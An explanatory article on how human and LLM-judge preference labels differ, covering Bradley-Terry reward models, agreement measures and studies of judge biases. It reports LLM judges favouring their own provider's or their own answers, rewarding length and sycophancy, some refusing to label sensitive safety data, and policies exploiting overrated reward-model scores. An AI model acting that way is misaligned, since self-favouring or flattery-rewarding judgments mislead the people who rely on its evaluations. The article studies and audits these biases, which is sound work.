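# Human and LLM-judge preference labels: how they differ, and what the difference does to reward models and their audits

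## Preference labels, reward models and how agreement is measured

A preference label records which of two responses to the same prompt a labeller judged better. The labeller may be a human annotator or an LLM judge, which is a large language model (LLM) prompted to compare or score responses. AI developers collect these labels because no formula lets a program check much of what people want from a chatbot, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Developers use the labels to train a reward model, which gives any response a numerical score, and then use the scores to train the chatbot. People supplied the labels at first, but since 2022 LLM judges have taken over much of the work at a small fraction of the price. Human annotators and LLM judges often disagree, and part of the disagreement is systematic. A reward model can learn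 a labeller's systematic bias from its training labels, and a test that relies on the same labeller can then miss it.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, takes an example from PRISM, a public dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. A user asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 answered that as of its last update the president was Cyril Ramaphosa, and advised checking a recent source because political positions can change. The user preferred GPT-4's answer, and the label records only that preference, not the reason for it. The user may have preferred the correct name, the caution or the extra length, all of which favor GPT-4's answer in this case.

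In other comparisons neither answer is wrong. In *Lecture 8* of his course, Lambert gives an example in which the annotator prefers a reply that adds the year the city became the capital and mentions the Eiffel Tower over the bare reply "Paris". Annotators often mark such choices on a graded scale from "A much better" to "B much better", sometimes with a tie option. Developers usually discard the grades before training and keep only the winner.

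### From labels to a reward model

Most reward models rest on a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In their model every item has a positive strength, and the chance that one item beats another is its own strength divided by the sum of the two. If r(A) stands for the logarithm of A's strength, this becomes

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

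A reward model gives each response A a score, r(A). Suppose it scores the Ramaphosa answer 2.0 and the Zuma answer 0.5. The difference is 1.5, and sigmoid(1.5) is 0.82, so the model predicts that a labeller will prefer the Ramaphosa answer 82% of the time. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction because only the difference matters, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

Training adjusts the scores to fit the labels. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) derives the usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the labeller's choice. The loss is −ln(0.82), or 0.20, if the labeller picks the Ramaphosa answer, and −ln(0.18), or 1.70, if the labeller picks the Zuma answer. Each training step raises the score of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, in proportion to the probability the model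 gave to the rejected one, so the unexpected label changes the scores about four and a half times as much as the expected one. Over many labels, the predicted probabilities approach the observed frequencies. If labellers prefer one kind of response to another 80% of the time, the gap in score settles near ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39.

To build such a model, developers typically take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with a small one that produces a single number. Liu and colleagues work through the simplest version, in which the score is a weighted sum of features of the response. Training is then an ordinary logistic regression on the differences in features between the two responses. If longer responses win more often than their other features explain, the weight on length will be positive. Real reward models have thousands of unnamed features, but the same logic applies.

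Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three stages. Developers first fine-tune a language model on good example answers, then train a reward model on human preference labels. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) has the same stages, but an LLM judge supplies the preference labels. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (Lee, Phatale and colleagues, 2023), the judge's prompt contains instructions, sometimes a few worked examples, then the text and two candidate responses, and ends at the point where the judge must name the better one. Lee, Phatale and colleagues take the probabilities that the judge assigns to "1" and "2", and train the reward model on the resulting split, say 0.6 to 0.4, instead of on an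 all-or-nothing choice.

### Where labellers enter

Preference labels are used to train reward models, to score them on benchmarks and to audit them. A reward model benchmark contains comparisons with a known winner and measures how often the model scores the winner higher. An audit tests whether a reward model favours some feature of a response, such as length, more than the reference labels do. Reference labels are the labels an evaluator treats as correct, and they need not come from people. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) lists benchmarks whose reference labels come from checkable correctness, a majority of human votes, a single person, social media upvotes, or people working with an AI. Errors in the training labels distort a reward model's scores, and errors in the reference labels mislead evaluators about those scores. If the same LLM judge supplies both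 sets of labels, its mistakes are counted as correct answers.

LLM judges at first replaced human labels for only part of the training data. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant at the AI company Anthropic without human labels for harm. They had a model write two responses to a harmful prompt, then asked a model, in a multiple-choice question, which response better fit a principle from a list of roughly ten, which they called a constitution. They kept human labels for helpfulness, so their reward model learned from both kinds of label. Their reasons for replacing human labels included that RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of them, that nobody can summarise what so many labels add up to, and that changing the objective means collecting new ones. Lee and colleagues, at Google, later replaced all the human labels on three tasks,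 and people rated the resulting policies about as highly as RLHF policies, or higher.

Price was another major reason for using LLM labels. In 2023 Lee and colleagues put an LLM label at $0.06, less than a tenth of the price of a human one. By 2026, according to Lambert, a human label cost about a dollar, and sometimes more than ten, while an LLM label cost less than a cent. *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026) estimates $1.30 for a human-labelled comparison, based on what an earlier project paid its crowdworkers, and one to two cents for a synthetic one. The synthetic price includes generating the conversation and both responses, as well as 32 votes by the judge. At these rates, $1,000 buys 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 synthetic ones on helpfulness.

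Lambert writes in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook, that the balance of human and AI labels behind the latest models is unknown, and that as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and an account of how it was collected. The largest recent human sets released for models are the HelpSteer collections from the chip company Nvidia. Human data is expensive, with Lambert describing a contract of about $500,000 with a data vendor as a small one, and companies keep theirs secret because they regard it as a competitive advantage. The datasets available to researchers are often small. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that MultiPref, for example, has 10,461 comparisons with four annotations each, from a pool of 227 annotators, and that about 26% of the annotations are ties after a filter for length.

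An LLM judge may filter even public data before it is used to train a reward model. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (2026) took training data from four public collections, had a large Qwen model judge each comparison again, and discarded those where the model contradicted the original label. This is a sensible way to remove mistakes, but it also removes every comparison that the original labeller got right and the judge got wrong, so none of the remaining labels contradicts the judge, whatever their source.

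### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest way to compare two labellers is percent agreement, the share of comparisons on which they choose the same response. But some of that agreement can be due to chance. Two labellers who choose by coin toss agree half the time, and chance agreement is higher when labellers share a habit. Suppose two labellers never read the responses, and each independently picks the longer one 80% of the time. Both pick the longer response on 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of comparisons and the shorter on 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, so they agree on 68%. Banerjee and colleagues note that Anthropic's researchers reported only 63% agreement on their own helpfulness data, which came from people who had read the responses.

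Cohen's kappa corrects for this. *DeepSurvey* (2026) uses the standard definition, in which p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement one would expect by chance from how often each labeller uses each category:

kappa = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. For the two labellers who tend to pick the longer response, p_o and p_e are both 0.68, so kappa is 0.

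The kappa of zero, however, depends on coding the choices as "longer" and "shorter", which studies rarely do. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), for example, codes them by the side each response appeared on. If the longer response appears on the left in half of the comparisons, each labeller picks the left response half the time, and chance agreement falls to 50%. The same 68% agreement then gives a kappa of 0.36. Kappa corrects only for habits that show up in its categories, so in practice it counts a shared preference for length as genuine agreement.

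Kappa is still worth reporting because agreement percentages from different comparisons can mislead. On helpfulness, Banerjee and colleagues found 84% agreement between two LLM judges and 72% between one judge and one of their human annotators, yet the kappas were 0.44 and 0.43. The human figure rests on only 50 comparisons. These results imply chance agreement of about 71% for the two judges and 51% for the judge and the human. The judges were choosing between a trained model's response and a reference response, and they probably favoured the same side most of the time. When labellers use two choices equally often, 80% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.6. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) attributes the gap between 80% agreement and a kappa of 0.59 in a study it cites to the dominance of one rating, but two evenly used ratings would have produced nearly the same gap.

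### Human agreement as a benchmark

People disagree with each other, so evaluators commonly ask whether a judge agrees with people as well as people agree among themselves. In *DeepSurvey*, a project on automatic literature surveys, the average kappa was 0.70 between human experts and 0.65 between the LLM judge and the experts. Of the 54 judges tested in *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 had scores that correlated strongly with human scores, and 27 of those also passed a comparison with human-human kappa, which averaged 0.80. Correlation is the easier test because it measures only whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that scores every answer one point higher than people do correlates perfectly with them, even though it never gives the same score.

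Judge-human agreement can be fairly compared with agreement among humans only if both are measured on the same material. Lee and colleagues reported that their best judge agreed with human labels on 78% of summarisation comparisons, against an estimated 73 to 77% among humans. But the judge was tested only on comparisons where the annotators had been highly confident, while the human estimate was for the original dataset, so the judge probably had the easier task. Agreement among humans can also be very low, which makes it an easy standard for a judge to meet. In the study by Banerjee and colleagues, the two annotators agreed on 60% of summary comparisons, with a kappa of 0.21, and the judge agreed with each of them more often than they agreed with each other.

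### Position swapping

LLM judges sometimes choose a response because of its position. To detect this, researchers show the judge each pair twice, in opposite orders. Lee and colleagues found that their largest judge picked the same position both times on 18% of pairs, their middle one on 21% and their smallest on 56%. In these cases, the largest mostly picked the first position and the two smaller ones the second. They averaged the two results to correct for this. Han and Kim record a tie if a judge picks different models in the two orders, and found their five judges consistent across orders on 78 to 89% of comparisons. Banerjee and colleagues shuffle the order across the 32 votes and take the majority. These remedies address only position bias. A judge that favours longer responses will favour them in both orders, so its choices will still look consistent.

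### Single comparisons and rankings of models

A judge that is unreliable on single comparisons can still rank models well. Han and Kim had five LLM judges decide 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between the answers of two anonymous models. Kappa with the human votes was low for every judge, from 0.05 to 0.30. They then ranked the nine models by human votes and by each judge's verdicts, and compared the rankings using Kendall's tau. Tau is the number of model pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a kappa of 0.27 but a tau of 0.89, because it put 34 of the 36 pairs in the same order as the human votes. GPT-6 Luna had a kappa of 0.05 and a tau of 0.17, with 21 of the 36 pairs in the human order.

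Part of the low kappa comes from the study's design. Han and Kim left out tied human votes but let the judges declare ties, so every tie by a judge counted as a disagreement. Each comparison also had only one user's vote. Averaging explains much of the remaining gap between agreement on single labels and agreement on rankings, because each pair of models met in about 120 comparisons, and errors in opposite directions largely cancel over that many. *ProactBench* (2026) reports a similar gap among LLM judges, with kappas of 0.35 to 0.46 on single labels and rank correlations of 0.64 to 0.89. Agreement on single labels is therefore a poor guide to agreement on rankings, and vice versa. *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference* (2025) found that the judges that look best on single comparisons are often not the best at reproducing the human ranking of models.

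### Random and systematic disagreement

A reward model also averages over labels, because it fits one scoring rule to many thousands of them. The effect of this averaging depends on whether the errors in the labels lean in one direction. Suppose people compared 1,000 pairs of responses and preferred the longer response 500 times and the shorter 500 times, so they had no overall preference for length. Two judges each agree with the people on 800 pairs. One judge errs at random, favouring the longer response in 100 of its mistakes and the shorter in the other 100. The other judge favours the longer response in all 200 of its mistakes.

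| | People | Judge with random errors | Judge with errors towards length |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Longer" labels where people chose the longer | 500 | 400 | 500 |
| "Longer" labels where people chose the shorter | 0 | 100 | 200 |
| All "longer" labels | 500 | 500 | 700 |
| Agreement with people | – | 80% | 80% |
| Cohen's kappa | – | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Score advantage for the longer response | 0 | 0 | 0.85 |

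Percent agreement and kappa are identical for the two judges. The last row shows what a reward model would learn if response length were its only input. It would learn no length preference from the random judge's labels or from the human labels. The longer response wins 70% of the time in the other judge's labels, so under the Bradley-Terry formula the model would learn to give longer responses a bonus of ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85.

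The same thing happens on individual pairs. Suppose 60% of people prefer the shorter of two responses. The random judge flips one label in five, so the shorter response wins 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 56% of the judge's labels. A reward model fitted to these labels still scores the shorter response higher, but by a smaller margin. The length-biased judge keeps every label that favors the longer response and flips two in five of those that favor the shorter one. The shorter response then wins only 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of the labels, and the reward model scores the longer response higher. If the judge flips labels at that rate on every pair, it overturns the human majority wherever between 50% and 83% of people prefer the shorter response.

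Collecting more labels reduces the effect of random errors but not of systematic ones. In 1,000 labels from the random judge, the share of "longer" will typically differ from 50% by a point or two by chance, and in 100,000 by a fraction of a point. The other judge's 20-point excess is as large with 100,000 labels as with 1,000. Experiments with artificial noise confirm that reward models can tolerate many random errors. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) randomly altered 33.6% of 300,000 preference labels and found that reward models still improved with size along much the same curve, though the fit was slightly looser. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a reward model trained with a random quarter of its labels corrupted scored 0.804 on a standard benchmark, close to the result with clean labels. With entirely random labels it scored 0.532, about what guessing would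 achieve.

A judge's systematic errors can be random noise for the reward model. For example, a judge may favour whichever response comes first. The reward model scores each response separately, without the order as input, so if the order was random, the errors follow no pattern it can learn. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) proves a general version of this. If a scoring function only changes sign when the two responses are swapped, as r(A) − r(B) does, error rates that differ by position are equivalent to a single error rate for both positions. The reward model can learn a judge's bias towards length, confident wording or formatting, because these features are in the text it scores.

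Human labels can also be biased. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) hypothesize that sustained stress might change what annotators reward. They argue that aggregating labels would not remove a shift in a common direction, even if every annotator worked independently, but they have not measured such a shift. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human labels are "high-noise and low-bias" and LLM labels "low-noise and high-bias". This is plausible because a single LLM judge may label a whole dataset with the same bias, whereas the individual biases of 227 annotators partly cancel.

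A small bias in the labels can become a large one in the policy. Policy training searches for responses that score well, so, as Liu and colleagues point out, it can concentrate on responses that the reward model overrates, including kinds that were rare or absent in the labelled data. Even if a bonus for length barely lowers a reward model's accuracy on a benchmark, it rewards the policy for writing at length on every prompt.

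To tell the two kinds of error apart, an analyst has to sort the disagreements by some feature and count how many go each way. Han and Kim found that a simulation with purely random errors could account for each judge's ranking of the nine models, so they could not detect a lean from the rankings alone. They did find one when they sorted the verdicts by the company behind each model. Compared with the human voters, three of the five judges favoured models from their own provider more, and all five rated Mistral's and Alibaba's models lower.

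## How often humans and LLM judges agree on the same comparisons

### The MT-Bench figure

The claim that an LLM judge agrees with people about as often as people agree with each other comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023). Six models answered the 80 two-part questions in MT-Bench, which cover subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Then 58 people, mostly graduate students, cast about 3,000 votes on pairs of answers, and GPT-4 compared the same answers. On the first part of each question, GPT-4 agreed with a human voter 85% of the time, and two human voters agreed with each other 81% of the time.

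Both percentages leave out ties. Zheng and colleagues counted a comparison as a tie when GPT-4's choice changed with the order of the answers, so the 85% leaves those out too. That left 859 of the 1,343 comparisons between GPT-4 and a person. With ties included, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and a person and 63% between two people. Guessing among three options would give 33%.

Leaving out ties also makes weak judges look better. On about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, GPT-4 agreed with users 64% of the time and an early Claude model 53%. Without ties, the figures were 87% and 84%. In a separate test on pairs of similar answers, Claude made the same choice after the answers were swapped only 24% of the time, compared with 65% for GPT-4. Many of Claude's unreliable choices were probably counted as ties and therefore excluded from the 84% figure.

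Average agreement also depends on which models are compared. The six in MT-Bench ranged from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had not been trained to follow instructions and won only 2 to 15% of its comparisons, depending on the subject. Agreement between GPT-4 as a judge and people rose from 70% for closely matched models to nearly 100% for the most uneven pairs. If all six models had been equally good, the same judge and voters would probably have agreed about 70% of the time.

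Agreeing with human voters four points more often than they agree with each other does not make GPT-4 a better judge than a person. Two voters disagree when exactly one of them departs from the majority, whereas a judge that always sides with the majority disagrees with a voter only when that voter departs from it. If each voter sided with the majority on 89.4% of comparisons, two voters would agree on 0.894² + 0.106² = 81%, as in MT-Bench, and such a judge would agree with a voter on 89%. GPT-4 reached 85%. The calculation assumes that all comparisons were equally contentious, which they were not, so 89% is an upper limit on how often such a judge would agree with a voter.

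When a voter disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the voter GPT-4's explanation. Voters called it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their choice in 34%. Some of the disagreements were therefore not deeply held, although a fluent explanation can also lead people to abandon a correct answer.

### Variation across tasks: JUDGE-BENCH

A judge's agreement with people can vary widely from task to task, which a single average does not show. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) ran 11 models on JUDGE-BENCH, a collection of 20 datasets with more than 70,000 human-labelled items. Most of the labels are ratings or categories, so the results do not directly measure agreement on preferences. GPT-4o, which did best overall, had an average kappa of 0.28 on the categorical labels. Its kappa was 0.84 on a test of instruction following,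 0.72 on the factual consistency of summaries, 0.05 on the Topical Chat set of chatbot dialogues, and −0.24 on a dataset about conversation safety.

Disagreement among the human labellers does not account for this range. Bavaresco and colleagues estimated how well a single person agrees with the pooled human label, which gives a rough ceiling for a judge. On factual consistency the ceiling was 0.74, and GPT-4o nearly reached it. On Topical Chat the ceiling was 0.58, but GPT-4o scored only 0.05. On the safety conversations the ceiling was just 0.27, but GPT-4o's agreement with people was below even chance. Some models refused to label sensitive material, and Bavaresco and colleagues replaced those refusals with random labels, but random labels pull kappa towards zero and cannot by themselves make it negative.

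All the models agreed more closely with people on human-written text than on machine-written text. This is a drawback for preference labelling, where both responses usually come from a model.

### Data-science reports: DSArena

DSArena is a website where users upload data with a question, and two anonymous models each produce a complete analysis with code, charts and a written report. *DSArena* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports 2,038 votes from 779 users on 12 models, and tests three LLM judges on 500 of the comparisons. GPT-5.6 Luna agreed with the user's vote on 66.2% of them, MiMo V2.6 Pro on 66.6% and Claude Sonnet 5.5 on 67.2%. Neither users nor judges could declare a tie, so guessing would give 50% agreement, and the judges' kappa is about 0.33. Each comparison has a single vote, from the user who set the task, so the study can't measure how often humans agree with each other.

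Sun and colleagues then looked for features that distinguished the users' choices from the judges'. For each feature, they took the comparisons in which one analysis had more of it than the other, and counted how often the users and the judges chose that analysis.

| Analysis chosen | Users | Average of three judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| More figures | 69.7% | 56.7% | +13.0 |
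| More pages | 68.9% | 57.6% | +11.3 |
| Faster to finish | 37.4% | 31.1% | +6.3 |
| More files produced | 64.9% | 71.7% | −6.8 |
| More tool calls | 60.6% | 67.9% | −7.3 |

Users and judges differed by less than three points on the number of words and of tables. The two largest gaps, on figures and pages, need some caution because the 500 comparisons are probably unusual in some way. Across all 2,038 votes, users chose the report with more figures 57.2% of the time and the one with more pages 50.4% of the time. The users' rates in the sample differ from these by 12 and 18 points, which would hardly ever happen in a random quarter of the votes. Users' preference for figures across all votes is about as strong as the judges' preference in the sample.

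The judges put more weight on statistical method than users did. In one survival analysis, which estimates how long it takes for an event to happen, the user and the judges chose different reports. Two of the judges said their choice handled incomplete follow-up properly and did not treat a non-significant difference as proof of no difference, even though the other report had stronger charts. In 37 comparisons, the judges agreed that one report had the better figures and the other was more correct. Users chose the more correct report in 15 of these, and the judges chose it in 25 to 29. But the judges decided which report was more correct, and if they were wrong, the users' choices were better than these counts suggest.

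Replacing the users with judges also changed the ranking of the 12 models. The Spearman correlation with the users' ranking (1 for identical rankings, about 0 for unrelated ones) was 0.64 for Claude Sonnet 5.5, 0.54 for MiMo V2.6 Pro and 0.46 for GPT-5.6 Luna. Han and Kim's best judge came much closer to the human ranking, but they had about 120 comparisons for each pair of models, against about eight in the DSArena sample. The models in the middle of DSArena's leaderboard also have similar ratings, which imply that the fifth would beat the tenth only about 62% of the time. Two sets of 500 human votes would therefore not give identical rankings either, so the study can't show how much of the mismatch comes from the judges.

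### Psychological depth in stories

The gap was much larger for fiction. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), seven students of English and psychology read 60 pairs of short stories and chose the better one in each. The stories in each pair had the same premise, but one came from a reasoning model, which is trained to work through a problem at length before it answers, and the other from a model without that training. The LLM judge, a combination of Llama and Qwen models, rated every story from 1 to 5 on five qualities, including empathy and engagement, and the story with the higher average counted as its choice. The students gave 55.2% of their votes to the reasoning models' stories, while the judge preferred those stories in 59 of the 60 pairs (98.3%).

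The judge favoured reasoning models even where readers leaned the other way. Readers leaned towards GPT-5 over the older GPT-4o, with 60 to 63% of votes, but gave DeepSeek-R1 only 42.9% against DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training. The judge chose R1 in 19 of the 20 pairs comparing it with V3. All seven readers agreed on three of the 60 pairs, choosing V3 in one and a reasoning model in two. The judge chose the reasoning model in all three.

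The judge nearly always chose the reasoning model, but the usual agreement figures would hide this. Across all the qualities, it agreed with the majority of readers 64.9% of the time, while two readers agreed with each other only 53.9% of the time, barely more than chance. By this comparison, which made GPT-4 well known as a judge, the judge did better than people. But its agreement mostly reflects how often the majority of readers chose the reasoning model too. On overall preference between the two DeepSeek models, it agreed with the majority in just 30% of pairs.

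The comparison is also uneven because it measures how often the judge agrees with a majority of raters, but how often individual raters agree with each other. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (2026), a study of judges on code summaries, found that pooled labels often make LLM judges appear to match or surpass humans when the human raters disagree. A fairer test compares both the judge and individual raters with the same majority. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) includes figures for such a test on the persuasiveness of arguments. The judge matched the majority 72% of the time, two raters agreed with each other 56% of the time, and individual raters matched the majority 65% of the time on average. Using the majority as the standard for both reduces the judge's lead from 16 points to 7.

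On average, the story judge scored the reasoning model's story just 0.41 points higher on the five-point scale, but it favored that story so consistently that the reasoning model won nearly every comparison. A reward model given only the winners would therefore be trained on an almost universal preference for reasoning models' stories.

The judge had seemed reliable beforehand because its ratings correlated at 0.64 with human ratings of 97 older stories, many of them by weaker models. That correlation is somewhat inflated, because the researchers used the same ratings to choose a model for each quality. The agreement was still respectable, but it did not carry over to pairs of stories by stronger, more evenly matched models. Part of the lean may come from style, since the judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences and GPT-5 writes shorter sentences than GPT-4o. R1 and V3 barely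 differ in sentence length, so this cannot explain the whole result.

### Where the gap is small and where it is large

LLM judges agree with people most often when a question has a definite answer. In *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026), eight trained annotators and GPT-5.4-mini checked a medical assistant's replies against the same 3,864 rubric items and agreed on 95.4% of them. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), which tests whether AI agents hold back when they should, GPT-5.4 matched the human majority on 97.1% of 277 responses. Such percentages can be high partly because most items have the same answer. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) also reports kappa, which corrects for this. Six annotators and a judge decided whether each of 90 responses broke a specified rule. The judge agreed with a person 86.7% of the time (kappa 0.71), and two people agreed with each other 88.9% of the time (kappa 0.76).

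A reference answer helps an LLM judge less if the judge relies on its wording. In *Reassessing High-Performing LLMs on Polish Medical Exams* (2026), six medical experts each marked 200 generated answers as correct or incorrect, with the official answer available. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the same and reached a kappa of 0.65 with the experts. When experts and LLM judges disagreed, the experts tended to react to clinically relevant errors, while the judges relied more on overlap with the reference answer and often missed errors elsewhere in the response.

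The evidence is mixed on whether LLM judges agree more with experts or with non-experts. In the JUDGE-BENCH study, every model's ratings correlated better with non-experts' ratings than with experts'. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found the opposite for two newer judges, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3.5. On coherence, consistency and relevance, their Krippendorff's alpha (a relative of kappa that also handles ratings) was 0.41 to 0.97 higher with experts than with crowdworkers. The crowdworkers agreed with the experts much less than the judges did, so the crowd labels may have been poor. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) found a similar pattern in emotional support, where two judges reached kappas of 0.63 to 0.72 with the average of two experts' ratings, while the average lay rating reached 0.41 to 0.53.

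Agreement between humans and LLM judges seems to depend more on having specific criteria than on the humans' expertise. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), five experts and LLM judges scored attempts to discover scientific laws. The judges' kappas with the pooled expert labels were 0.77 for memorisation, 0.82 for validity and 0.84 for structure, each within the range of agreement between pairs of experts. Agreement was much lower when clinical specialists and LLM judges compared whole answers from medical AI tools. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026) reports that they generally agreed on the best tool but not on the order of the rest. Kendall's tau with the specialists' rankings averaged 0.47 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.27 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers.

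The choice of human reference can change the agreement rate as much as the task does. Across the 13 healthcare studies that *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* compares, judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. One judge's agreement rate was 83% when it had to match at least one expert and 51% when it had to match the majority.

LLM judges and humans still agree less on close pairs, as Zheng and colleagues found in 2023. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) compared a newly trained caregiving assistant with other models in 400 pairs. The judge matched the human majority on 81.3% of them, with a kappa of 0.64. Kappa was 0.78 when the opponent was a small Qwen model and 0.43 when it was GPT-5.4. Annotators' comments on the closer pairs showed that they cared about different things.

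Agreement is also substantial when the comparison is between the responses a person chose as best and worst. In *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026), 20 crowdworkers chose the best and worst of four responses to each of 993 prompts, and GPT-4.1 ranked the same four. GPT-4.1 ranked the person's best response above their worst in 75.4% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. It agreed on the best response in 54.2% of cases and on the worst in 42.5%, compared with 25% for guessing. The study doesn't report how often people agreed with each other. Agreement on the two middle responses would probably be lower than 75%, since people presumably found those harder to tell apart.

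On open-ended tasks, labellers often disagree about whether either option is better. *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026) had people and two LLM judges compare 150 pairs of research ideas, with ties allowed. The judges gave the same label as a person in 64 to 65% of cases, while two people agreed with each other in only 44%. But person-judge pairs and pairs of people both picked opposite winners in no more than 10% of cases. In *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026), five annotators compared 120 pairs of answers, and in 63% of their disagreements one annotator called a tie and the other picked a winner. When both annotators picked a winner, their average kappa was 0.68.

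Even with ties removed, not every judge reaches the MT-Bench level of agreement. Annotators in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) called 39 of 96 comparisons ties. Of the other 57, the judge's ranking matched their preference in 41 (72%). The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 59% to 82%.

### Whether newer judges agree more

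Agreement between LLM judges and people has not visibly risen since 2023. GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of untied MT-Bench comparisons, while three much stronger judges reached only 66 to 67% in DSArena. The comparisons have become harder, so the lower figures do not show that judges have become worse. MT-Bench included models that lost nearly every time, whereas DSArena included only models that could reliably complete a whole analysis, and its users judged the reports against their own needs.

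The story study is one of the few that give older and newer judges the same items, which a fair test requires. On the older stories, Qwen3.5-397B, released in 2026, had an average correlation of 0.57 with human ratings, while Llama 3.1 70B, from 2024, had 0.61 with the same number of worked examples in its prompt. The newer model was better on engagement and worse on narrative complexity. On the new pairs, Qwen preferred the reasoning model in 98% of the comparisons it did not tie, so it was no closer to the readers' even split. In Han and Kim's study, GPT-6 Luna had a much lower kappa with Chatbot Arena voters than the older Claude Haiku 4.5. In *AgentAbstain*, the newer model did better, with GPT-5.4 at 97.1% agreement and Claude Haiku 4.5 at 87.7%, but Haiku is a small model, so the difference may be due to size instead of age.

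In *A Multi-Agent LLM Framework for Personalized Health Checkup Interpretation and Guidance* (2026), two human evaluators compared 120 pairs of health-advice answers and chose the same answer in 110. The LLM judges, which included the recent models Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol, agreed with the evaluators less than the evaluators agreed with each other. The judges mostly scored each answer separately, whereas the evaluators compared pairs, and this may have lowered the judges' agreement with them.

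Newer LLM judges seem more consistent when the order of the two answers is swapped. GPT-4 made the same choice in both orders for 65% of pairs of similar MT-Bench answers. *Distill, Debate, Discover* used two LLM judges to compare research ideas on novelty, feasibility and expected effectiveness. On these criteria, one judge made the same choice in both orders at least 89% of the time, and the other at least 80%. The two judges also agreed with each other in 82% of cases, far more often than they agreed with people.

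LLM judges agree so closely with each other that adding more of them does little to improve agreement with humans. In the study of clinical tools, a panel of LLM judges had an average tau of −0.07 with the specialists, worse than two of the three individual judges. *LLMAdBench* (2026) tested eight judges on human choices between responses that contained advertising, with ties allowed. The best single judge matched the human label 48 to 50% of the time, depending on the criterion, and a majority vote of all eight did no better. Five of the eight, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, agreed especially closely with one another. Qwen3-8B, a small model, beat the whole panel after training on human preferences, so for this task the human labels contained information about people's preferences that the eight general-purpose judges together lacked.

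## What human annotators and LLM judges reward differently

Agreement rates measure how often people and LLM judges choose the same response, but not which features lead them to choose it. Researchers can study this by counting how often each chooses the response with more of a given feature, as Sun and colleagues did for figures and pages in DSArena. These counts are hard to interpret because features tend to occur together. A longer answer usually also has more facts, headings and examples, and a labeller who prefers it may care about any of these. Some researchers therefore produce two versions of the same answer that differ mainly in one feature, and have people and models choose between them.

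### Isolating one feature

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, built counterfactual pairs of answers for five features: length, structure (such as lists), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (flattering the user or agreeing too readily). They had GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice, first to add the feature and then to take it out again, and compared the two rewrites. They left out the original because a rewrite may also correct a mistake or smooth the wording, and a labeller may prefer it for that reason. Comparing two rewrites meant that both versions had the side effects of rewriting.

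The short and long versions of an answer can still differ in more than length. In one example, the short answer states in a single line that exercise improves cardiovascular health, strengthens muscles and reduces stress. The longer version adds jogging, cycling, a daily minimum of 30 minutes and the hormone cortisol, so it also has more information and more technical language.

The researchers made 100 pairs per feature. The questions for length, structure and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, the researchers generated questions that express an opinion, such as whether modern art is just lazy compared with classical techniques. For vagueness, they used research questions about language processing, where a vague answer is clearly a flaw. Three people judged each pair and could call a tie, and the majority decided. Crowdworkers judged the pairs for four of the features. Three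 of the researchers, who knew the study's aim, judged the vagueness pairs because those questions needed expertise.

Four reward models and three LLM judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) then chose between the same versions. For each pair, let m be 1 if the model prefers the version with more of the feature and 0 otherwise, and let h be the same for the human majority. Over N pairs,

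skew = (1/N) Σ m

miscalibration rate = (1/N) Σ |m − h|.

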